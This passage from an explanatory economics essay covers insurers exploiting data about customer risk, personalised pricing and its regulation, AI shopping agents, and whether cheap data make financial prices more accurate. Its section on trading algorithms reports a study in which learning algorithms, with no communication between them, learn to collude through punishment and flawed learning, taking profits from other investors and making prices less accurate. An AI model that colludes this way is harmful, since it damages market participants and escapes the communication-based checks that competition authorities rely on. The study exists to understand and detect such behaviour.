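This gives a profit of about $1,563 in patterns A and B and $1,063 in pattern C. Profit would be highest, at $2,000, if there were no gap, because customers could then infer nothing about their risk from their own habits.

An insurer that alone knows the pattern would like to tailor its menu to it. But the riskier group is the one that gets full cover, so customers could work out the pattern from the menu. The insurer does best by hiding some patterns and revealing others:

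1. In patterns A and B, it offers everyone the same policy, full cover for $5,000.
2. Customers infer that the pattern is A or B. On average across the two, a third of indulgent customers and two-thirds of disciplined ones are vulnerable, so both groups expect to lose $3,000.
3. Everyone is therefore willing to pay $5,000, and the insurer keeps the entire surplus.
4. In pattern C, it reveals the pattern and offers the usual menu.

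This earns the insurer an average of $1,688 per customer. If the insurer also hid pattern C, it would earn only $1,563, because customers would then average over all three patterns and their habits would matter again.

In the full model, the correlation between habits and vulnerability can take any value within a range. The insurer pools all the values on one side of a threshold and discloses each value on the other side exactly. It sets the threshold so that, on average across the pooled values, habits reveal nothing about risk. Withholding some of the values on the disclosed side would lower profit, because the squared term in the profit formula makes the average profit from known gaps higher than the profit from their average.

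The insurer also has to commit to this policy in advance. Otherwise it would offer the $5,000 policy in pattern C too, and customers would stop believing that the offer meant A or B. Brunnermeier and colleagues report from ongoing work that the insurer gains much less from its data without this commitment, but only if customers draw perfect inferences.

### Customers who believe what they are told

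Few people could work out a correlation from a list of insurance policies, so the model includes two other kinds of customer. Naive customers ignore anything the insurer reveals and assume the average pattern. Gullible customers also draw no inferences from the menu, but they believe whatever the insurer tells them. The table shows average results per customer for the example, rounded to the nearest dollar.

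| | Insurer's profit | Customers' gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the pattern | $1,563 | $375 | $1,938 |
| Insurer knows it, customers infer correctly | $1,688 | $125 | $1,813 |
| Insurer knows it, customers are naive | $1,635 | $229 | $1,865 |
| Insurer knows it, customers are gullible | $2,125 | −$917 | $1,208 |
| Insurer has to publish it | $1,396 | $375 | $1,771 |

Gullible customers would be better off without insurance. In pattern C, for example, the insurer tells them that the pattern is A. Disciplined customers then think they are at high risk, and pay $6,500 for a policy that covers one and a half times any loss but pays out only $2,250 on average. Indulgent customers, who really are at high risk, think they are fairly safe and get 25 per cent cover. As in Villeneuve's model, low-risk customers end up with more cover than high-risk ones.

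Gullible customers raise the insurer's profit whatever the true correlation is. With naive customers, the insurer earns more than it would without data, but only on average, because it can't change what they believe. In this example, naive customers even do slightly better than customers who infer correctly, because the insurer can't persuade them that their habits don't matter.

Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez (2026), in *Supplementary appendix to Inverse Selection*, compared two ways to protect customers, one of which is to make the insurer publish what it knows. In the example, this raises customers' gain from $125 to $375, but total surplus falls. Before disclosure, the insurer gave everyone in patterns A and B full cover. Once customers can tell the two patterns apart, the insurer has to screen again, and the safer group loses part of its cover.

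The other remedy is competition from an ordinary insurer, which doesn't know the correlation and offers a menu suited to the average one. The insurer with the data then has to leave its customers more of the surplus. If the rival's offer isn't too generous, the insurer with the data responds by pooling more correlations. More people get full cover, so total surplus rises and customers are better off, even though they learn less about their risk. The insurer's profit falls. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest that teaching people how companies use their data may protect them better than making the data public.

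Competition may help less if every insurer has its own data. Abrardi, Colombo and Tedeschi (2025), in *Pretending Ignorance Is Bliss*, modelled two insurers with separate, imperfect estimates of a customer's risk, and found that at least one of them always makes a profit. A rival that charges less may not win the customer, because a customer who knows that insurers have better data may take an unusually low price as a sign of being low-risk and decide that the cover isn't worth buying.

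A lack of adverse selection doesn't prove that both sides of a market know the same things. Cowen and Tabarrok cited Cawley and Philipson's life insurance study as a sign that information had become more symmetric, but Abrardi and colleagues note that Cawley and Philipson themselves suspected that insurers knew more than their customers.

### Prices based on what each buyer would pay

A seller can also learn from data how much a customer is willing to pay. Unlike risk, willingness to pay doesn't affect the cost of serving the customer, so the seller uses it only to set the price.

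Suppose 180 people might watch a concert online. Sixty value it at $10, 60 at $20 and 60 at $30. If the organiser has to charge everyone the same, a price of $20 brings in the most money, $2,400. The people who value the concert at $10 miss it, although letting them watch would cost the organiser nothing.

If the organiser knows everyone's value, it can charge each person that amount. Everyone watches and total surplus reaches its maximum of $3,600, but the organiser gets all of it. Economists call this perfect price discrimination. It is allocatively efficient, but buyers lose the $600 they gained under a single price.

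Less precise data can lead to very different results. Suppose the data only sort people into three groups:

- The first has all 60 people who value the concert at $10, 20 who value it at $20 and 40 who value it at $30. Charging this group $10, $20 or $30 brings in $1,200 each time.
- The second has 10 people who value it at $20 and 20 who value it at $30. A price of $20 or $30 brings in $600.
- The third has the remaining 30 people, who all value it at $20 and pay $600 in total at that price.

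| Prices | Viewers | Organiser's profit | Buyers' surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 for everyone | 120 | $2,400 | $600 | $3,000 |
| Each person's own value | 180 | $3,600 | $0 | $3,600 |
| $10, $20 and $20 for the three groups | 180 | $2,400 | $1,200 | $3,600 |
| $30, $30 and $20 for the three groups | 90 | $2,400 | $0 | $2,400 |

In the last two rows, the seller uses the same data and earns the same profit, but one row is the best possible outcome for buyers and the other is the worst for society. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) proved that for any combination of profit and buyers' surplus within three limits, some way of dividing up the market produces it. The limits are these: buyers can't lose by taking part, the seller earns at least as much as with a single price, and total surplus can't exceed the most that trade can create.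 *A Note on ‘The Limits of Price Discrimination’* (Kuwahara, 2026) corrected a secondary claim in that article, about whether each group can always have one fixed price.

Which of the theorem's possible outcomes is likely depends on who controls the data. An organiser with complete data would choose the second row. In an earlier version of the article, Bergemann and colleagues (2013) observed that a company selling data to sellers has an incentive to sell as much as it can. A company that wanted to help buyers could instead tell sellers only which of the three groups each buyer is in. Even then, people would have a reason to hide how much they value the concert, because some of those who value it at $30 would pay $20, while everyone who values it at $10 would pay $10.

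Buyers' best case is harder to achieve when a seller offers several versions of a product. Haghpanah and Siegel (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-Product Price Discrimination*, found that this best case is guaranteed to be possible only if the seller would always choose to offer just its best version. When sellers compete, however, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris found in *On the Alignment of Consumer Surplus and Total Surplus* that the information that is best for consumers also maximises total surplus.

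### Stiglitz on data and market power

Stiglitz expects the worse outcomes to be common. In *The Revolution of Information Economics* (Stiglitz, 2017), he argued that companies such as Google and Facebook hold data no competitor can reproduce, which helps them stay dominant and charge different people different prices. He also worried that the resulting profits draw researchers away from more useful work.

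In the concert example, complete data would raise the organiser's profit by $1,200 but total surplus by only $600. If the data cost $1,000 to collect and analyse, the organiser would buy them, and society would be $400 worse off than with a single price. Stiglitz found the same gap between private and social returns in the testing of workers.

In an interview for The Markup's *How AI Could Undermine an Efficient Market Economy* (2022), he added that companies would come to prosper by being good at exploiting customers rather than satisfying them. He also said that markets are efficient because everyone faces the same price, and that personal prices undermine this.

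That last argument is strongest where competition keeps the common price close to cost. A seller with market power already charges too much, and a personal discount can let people buy who would otherwise go without, like the 60 people priced out of the concert. Jin also noted that data about buyers can help match them with suitable products.

But targeting doesn't always expand sales. Bergemann and colleagues describe a classic case from the economist Arthur Pigou, in which a seller serves two groups whose demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. If both groups buy at a single price, charging them different prices leaves total sales unchanged but shifts some units to people who value them less, so total surplus falls. Whether personal prices help or harm efficiency therefore depends largely on whether they attract new buyers.

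### Evidence of personalised prices

It is still unclear how often companies set prices this way. In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered eight companies that supply pricing tools and advice to explain how their products work. *Research Summaries* (FTC, 2025) describes what the agency's staff learned from six of them, including Mastercard and McKinsey. Some tools recommend prices, some sort shoppers into groups, and others decide which products a shopper sees first. They can use data such as a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements.

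The staff gave examples of how sellers could use such tools. A pharmacy could leave regular customers out of a promotion because they would probably buy anyway. A shop could show new parents more expensive baby thermometers at the top of their search results so that they pay more, even though each thermometer has the same price for everyone. These examples were hypothetical, and some of the companies denied that their tools set individual prices, so the summaries are better evidence of what sellers could do than of what shoppers pay.

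Evidence from actual prices is mostly anecdotal. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, describes a 2025 test in which a San Francisco reporter changed a browser's location and found that the same New York hotel rooms cost less for people in Phoenix or the Midwest. A whistleblower also alleged that a ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Smalley writes that there is limited public evidence that grocers, airlines and ride-hailing companies use personal data widely in pricing, though many people believe they do. In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine more companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to answer questions about the practice.

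Governments have started to regulate personalised pricing. *Personalized Pricing Scrutiny Expands as FTC Previews Activity* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the FTC proposed a policy in August under which companies may break the law if they use consumer data to set prices without adequately telling consumers. New York State already requires disclosure, and Seattle has banned personalised prices at large grocery chains from September 2027.

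On 12 November, New York City's council voted 44 to 5 for a broader ban, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. In *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, EPIC, a privacy group that supported the bill, urged the mayor to sign it. Smalley reports that New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland have similar bans.

If the concert organiser has to disclose that its prices are personal, buyers know to look elsewhere, but this helps only if someone else sells something similar. A ban on personal prices brings back the $20 price, which gives buyers $600 but shuts out the people who would pay only $10. New York City's bill tries to avoid this by allowing genuine, transparent discounts, such as those for students. The exception will be hard to police, because a seller could set the list price at $30 and give most people a personal discount.

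### AI agents that shop for the buyer

Buyers could also use their own machines, such as the AI agents that Shahidi and colleagues foresee. An agent could compare sellers, ask for quotes without revealing who the buyer is, or hide that the buyer is in a hurry. People had similar hopes for the internet. Stiglitz judged that easier search had increased competition for standard goods, but that technology had also made it easier to exploit buyers. He expected competition to be harder to increase in services, since their quality varies and people usually buy them locally.

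Suppose every concertgoer has an agent that can find the lowest price offered to anyone. If the organiser offers some people a $10 ticket, everyone gets one and revenue falls to $1,800, so the organiser goes back to charging everyone $20. Compared with perfect price discrimination, buyers are $600 better off in total, but 60 people miss the concert. The agents would need a rival concert to switch to in order to push the price below $20.

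In insurance, an agent with enough health data could estimate the correlation that only the insurer used to know, which would have much the same effect as publishing it. In the example, if customers already infer correctly, they would gain $250 each and total surplus would fall slightly. If they are gullible, they would go from losing $917 to gaining $375, and total surplus would rise by more than $560. An agent is therefore most valuable to people who would otherwise believe the insurer.

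To bargain well, an agent also needs its user's maximum price, which the seller wants to find out. If the agent's provider earns money from sellers too, it has a reason to share that price with them, and Jin's point about promises that are hard to enforce applies here as well. An agent that kept everything on the buyer's device would be safer, but it would have less information about what other people pay and how their risks turned out, which it needs to spot a bad deal.

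## Do machines and big data make financial prices more accurate?

Investors have paid for computers and data for decades, so there is a long record of how cheaper information affects prices in financial markets. Accuracy here is price informativeness, meaning how well an asset's price predicts its value.

### Why prices can't reveal everything

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, concluded that a competitive market has no equilibrium if research costs money and share prices always reveal everything that anyone knows about a company. An investor who paid for research could cancel it, read the price and do just as well. But if all investors did this, the price would no longer reflect any research, and a single investor who paid for some would make a profit.

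Their model resolves the paradox by adding noise: the supply of shares varies at random, for example because some owners suddenly need cash. Investors who see only the price can't tell whether it is high because of good news or because few people are selling. Research therefore keeps some of its value. The noise also gives people a reason to trade that the no-trade theorem leaves out.

Everyone in the model starts out alike and decides whether to pay for the research. As more people buy it, their trades push more of it into the price, which helps those who didn't pay. Buying stops when the advantage of being informed is worth exactly what it costs. At that point,

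1 − *ρ*² = (*e*²ᵃᶜ − 1)/*n*.

*ρ*² measures how much of the research the price reveals, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). *c* is the cost of the research, *a* is how strongly traders dislike risk, and *n* is the variation in the share's value that the research explains, divided by the variation it can't.

In the table below, research explains half the variation, so *n* is 1. Each trader would pay about $500 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $10,000, so *a* is 1/100,000. There is enough noise for about 10 per cent of traders to buy the research when it costs $20,000.

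| Cost of research | Traders who buy it | Share of the research that the price reveals | Trade between informed and uninformed ($10,000 row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 5% | 18% | 56 |
| $20,000 | 10% | 51% | 89 |
| $10,000 | 19% | 78% | 100 |
| $5,000 | 29% | 89% | 93 |
| $1,000 | 70% | 98% | 42 |
| $500 | 99% | 99% | 1 |

When research gets cheaper in this model, more people buy it and the price becomes more informative. As the cost falls, trade first grows and then almost disappears, because people with the same information have little reason to trade with each other. So if efficiency means accurate prices, Marwala and Hurwitz's prediction of more efficient markets with less trade holds in the model once information is cheap enough.

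The formula doesn't include the amount of noise. If research cost $20,000 and the random swings in supply doubled, the price would at first be less informative. That would make research more profitable, so the share of traders buying it would rise to about 20 per cent, at which point the price would be as informative as before.

### When quick data crowd out research

Investors choose between quick, rough data and slower, more careful analysis. When quick data becomes cheaper, the slower analysis can become unprofitable. Grossman and Stiglitz's model doesn't capture this effect because its traders can buy only one kind of research.

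Suppose a share is worth either $120 or $80, with equal probability, and trades at $100. An investment fund can find out which by spending $15 million on a three-month study. It can then buy or sell a million shares before the price reacts, making a profit of $20 million before costs. The fund therefore does the study, and the price ends up at the true value.

Now suppose cheap data on card payments become available immediately and point in the right direction 80 per cent of the time. Traders who use them push the price to $112 after good news or $88 after bad news. By the time the fund finished its study, it could expect to make only $12.8 million, so it doesn't start.

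| How often the quick data are right | Price after good quick data | Fund's expected profit before costs | Does the fund do the study? | Uncertainty left after three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quick data | $100 | $20.0 million | Yes | None |
| 60% | $104 | $19.2 million | Yes | None |
| 80% | $112 | $12.8 million | No | 64% |
| 95% | $118 | $3.8 million | No | 19% |

When the data are right 80 per cent of the time, the price is more accurate for the first three months and less accurate after that. Very unreliable data do not make the price less accurate, because it is still profitable to do the study.

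*Data abundance and asset price informativeness* (Dugast and Foucault, 2018) models this trade-off. When rough signals become cheaper, demand for precise ones can fall so much that prices become less informative. An earlier version made the same exception for very unreliable data.

Cheap data can also change how hard investors look for better signals. In *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (Dugast and Foucault, 2025), funds search data for variables that predict returns and stop when they find one that is good enough. More data make the best available predictors more precise but may lead some funds to search less.

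Analysts face a similar choice between forecasting next year's earnings and earnings several years ahead. According to *Does Big Data Improve Financial Forecasting?*, when short-term information becomes easier to obtain, analysts' short-term forecasts become more informative, but their long-term forecasts may get worse because they shift toward collecting short-term information.

### Share prices since 1960

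Bai, Philippon and Savov (2016), in *Have financial markets become more informative?*, found that the share prices of large American companies had become better at predicting earnings several years ahead. For each year from 1960, they tested whether companies with a high market value relative to their assets went on to earn more than others, after allowing for current earnings and industry. If cheap data had mainly crowded out deeper research, share prices should have become worse at predicting these earnings.

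For companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, prices in 2010 were 60 per cent more informative about earnings three years ahead than prices in 1960, and 80 per cent more informative about earnings five years ahead. They were only modestly more informative about earnings one year ahead, for which current earnings are already a good guide. Cheap short-term data may still have harmed long-term research, but other changes must have more than made up for it in these companies.

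The trend may depend on how researchers measure it. In a 2013 version of the study, Bai and colleagues used both share and bond prices and found no improvement since 1960.

Outside the S&P 500, prices appeared to become less informative. Bai and colleagues thought this was probably because the mix of companies had changed, and later companies were much more volatile. Farboodi, Matray and colleagues (2022), in *Where Has All the Data Gone?*, instead attributed the fall to investors gathering much more data about large, fast-growing companies than about others. They found that size mattered rather than index membership, since companies with similar characteristics had similarly informative prices whether or not they were in the index.

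Farboodi and colleagues also tried to measure how much data investors had. The usual measure of price informativeness can rise because companies' earnings are growing faster or have become more volatile, even if investors know no more about them. Farboodi and colleagues used a model to remove these effects and estimate how much of the uncertainty about each company's own earnings investors had resolved.

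| Type of company | 1960s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, high growth | 36% | 44% | 95% |
| Large, low growth | 4% | 10% | 3% |
| Small, high growth | 84% | 50% | 50% |
| Small, low growth | 6% | 10% | 17% |

The individual figures are rough. The estimate for small, high-growth companies dropped to 8 per cent in the 1970s, and the 95 per cent figure is a cap that Farboodi and colleagues imposed after one estimate exceeded 100 per cent. The divergence between large growth companies and the rest is better supported, and the number of analysts covering each kind of company is consistent with it.

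Investors have good reason to concentrate on large companies. Suppose a fund can buy 0.1 per cent of a company without moving the price much, and research costing $50,000 shows that the shares are 1 per cent too cheap. The fund makes $5 million if the company is worth $500 billion, but only $5,000, less than the research cost, if it is worth $500 million. As the largest companies grew, data about them became more valuable, so investors used most of the new computing power to analyse them.

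Prices don't necessarily become more informative when investors have more data. Farboodi and colleagues found that, for all four types of company they studied, someone who could see only the price would have learned less about a company's own prospects in recent decades than in the 1960s, because noise in prices had also grown.

*Identifying Price Informativeness* (Dávila and Parlatore, 2018) estimates how much an outside observer should rely on a share's price when predicting the company's earnings. On a scale from 0 (ignore the price) to 1 (rely on it completely), the median American share scored 0.02 and the mean was 0.05. Larger and more heavily traded companies scored higher. Even after decades of cheaper computing, most share prices seem far from the fully revealing prices in Grossman and Stiglitz's paradox.

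### Who profits from new data

Satellite images of car parks are a well-known example of data that only some investors can afford. Zsolt Katona, Marcus Painter and colleagues studied such images for large American retailers. Counts of parked cars helped predict a retailer's quarterly results, so investors who bought the counts could trade before the results came out. They profited at the expense of individual investors, who were often on the other side of these trades.

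Suppose the images show that a chain's car parks are half empty. A fund that has seen them sells shares at $50 to someone who hasn't, and the price falls to $45 when the company reports its sales. The fund gains $5 per share at the buyer's expense. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, profits like this pay for the research. If the images became cheaper, more funds would buy them and the price would fall sooner. The advantage of having the images would shrink, and someone who bought shares just before the results would lose less.

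Language models could have this effect on a much wider range of information, because they make company reports and news easier to analyse. Studies of ChatGPT outages have so far reached conflicting conclusions about whether the extra trading ChatGPT encouraged made prices more accurate.

### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, each trader is too small to affect the price. Traders who know that their orders move the price have a reason to trade less, and they make more money if their rivals also trade less. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that algorithms can learn to trade less in this way without being told to cooperate.

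In a simplified version of their market, two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $130, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1.

| Behaviour | Shares each trader buys | Price | Profit per trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 10,000 | $120 | $100,000 |
| They act as a cartel | 7,500 | $115 | $112,500 |

A cartel is hard to maintain because each member can gain by cheating. If one trader raises its order to 11,250 shares while the other keeps to 7,500, the price goes to $118.75. The trader that cheats makes about $126,600, and the other makes about $84,400.

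In the main simulations, two algorithms trade a new asset in each period, and both know exactly what it is worth. They trade alongside noise traders, who place random orders, and investors who ignore news and buy more when the price is low, as a trader relying on price charts might. A market maker sets the price using records of past orders and values.

Each algorithm uses Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. It keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each order size in each situation. A situation is defined by the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. After every trade, the algorithm adjusts one estimate slightly. At first it mostly picks order sizes at random, and later it nearly always picks the one with the highest estimate. The algorithms cannot communicate, and neither is given any information that the other exists.

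Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, continuing each run until neither algorithm had changed its strategy for a million periods. With little noise and many investors who ignored news, the algorithms' profits ended up about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel, or roughly 10 per cent above the competitive level. In the example, each trader would buy 8,750 shares and the price would stop at $117.50.

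Under these conditions, the algorithms sustain collusion through punishment. If the last price moved moderately towards the asset's value, both place small orders. If it moved a lot, which usually means someone placed a large order, both trade aggressively for a period or two, and profits fall. To test this explanation, Dou and colleagues forced one algorithm to place a larger order. It gained at first, but in the next period both traded aggressively and did worse. When the algorithms no longer had access to the previous price, the extra profits disappeared.

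Punishment fails when there is a lot of noise, because an algorithm can then infer little from a price jump about what the other algorithm did. It also fails when few investors ignore news. Even then, the algorithms earn more than they would under competition, because of a flaw in how they learn.

Suppose an algorithm correctly estimates that a large order earns $100 on average and a small one $90, and gives each new result a weight of 1 per cent. If random orders from other traders cause the large order to lose $5,000, the estimate falls to $49. The algorithm switches to small orders and, once it has stopped experimenting, never corrects the estimate. If the large order instead makes $5,000, the estimate rises to $149, but the algorithm keeps placing large orders and later results bring the estimate back down. Because only bad luck has a lasting effect, and large orders are more exposed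 to luck, two algorithms trading in the same market both tend to abandon large orders, and each benefits from the other's smaller orders. When Dou and colleagues forced one algorithm to trade more in these conditions, the other did not retaliate.

They call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both reduce liquidity, make prices less informative and widen the gap between price and value. When noise was low, all the extra profits came from the investors who ignored news. When noise was higher, most of the extra profits did. Adding more algorithms weakened the collusion. A 2023 draft of the study also noted the paradox that algorithms that rely on punishment need informative prices to monitor each other, but their collusion makes prices less informative.

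In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion", which normally means a secret agreement, because the study describes behaviour without agreement, communication or intent. The distinction matters legally because competition authorities look for communication or shared intent and would find neither. But the behaviour makes prices less accurate whatever it is called.

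A bigger uncertainty is whether real trading algorithms behave like this. The simulated algorithms took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, in a market with fixed rules and no new competitors. They were also much simpler than current AI systems. In a March 2025 version, Dou and colleagues explained that using identical algorithms helped collusion emerge but wasn't essential, and that a more advanced algorithm could disrupt the kind of collusion caused by flawed learning. They doubted that any firm would want to introduce one, since its rivals would follow and everyone's profits would fall. But a firm would gain nothing by waiting if it expected its rivals to upgrade anyway.

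Even so, the simulations show that better-informed machines don't necessarily make prices accurate. Both algorithms knew the asset's exact value and paid nothing to learn it, but the price still didn't fully reflect what they knew.

### When accurate prices improve investment

A more accurate share price creates surplus only if someone makes a better decision because of it. Suppose a company is considering building a factory for $100 million. The factory will be worth $150 million if demand for electric vans grows and $70 million if it doesn't, and managers think the two are equally likely. The factory's expected value is $110 million, so they build it, for an expected gain of $10 million.

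Now suppose that investors who study the van market know which outcome is coming, so the share price rises or falls when the company announces its plan. If managers learn from the price and build only when demand will grow, the expected gain rises to $25 million. The investors' research creates $15 million of surplus, in addition to any trading profits.

The car park images are different because the retailer's managers already know how much they have sold, so they learn nothing from a price that reflects those sales a week early. The traders who saw the images gain what others lose, and the money spent on the images may be wasted for society. Hirshleifer made this point long ago about the private return to learning news before others do. Early news could still help someone outside the company, such as a supplier deciding whether to give the retailer credit.

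Bai and colleagues distinguish forecasting efficiency from revelatory efficiency. Forecasting efficiency is how well prices predict a company's future, whether or not its managers already know the information in those prices. Revelatory efficiency is how much managers can learn from prices. A language model that summarises a company's annual report for investors may improve forecasting efficiency, but it adds little to revelatory efficiency because the managers already know what the report says.

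Bai and colleagues examined company investment to find out which kind had improved. Share prices had become better at predicting spending on research and development, but not spending on buildings and equipment. Investment had also become better at predicting later earnings, which suggests that managers were choosing projects with better information. If companies had only disclosed more of what they already knew, prices would have become more accurate but investment would not have improved.

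Companies might also have become better at gathering their own information while disclosing more of it, so Bai and colleagues compared different kinds of company. Price informativeness had risen more for growth companies, whose prospects depend on market trends that outsiders may judge as well as managers do, and for companies with more professional investors. These comparisons favour the view that investors were producing useful information, but they don't measure how much better off anyone was. According to figures they cite, American spending on working out what assets are worth rose from 0.3 per cent of national output in 1980 to about 1 per cent, and that cost has to be set against the gains from better investment.

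The uneven spread of data may also affect which companies can afford to invest. *Data and Markets* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2022) describes a feedback loop in which data about a company make its shares less risky to hold, so it can raise money more cheaply and grow. As it grows, it generates more data, which investors have more reason to study. A smaller company with an equally good project may have to pay more for capital, or go without, because too few investors find it worth studying.
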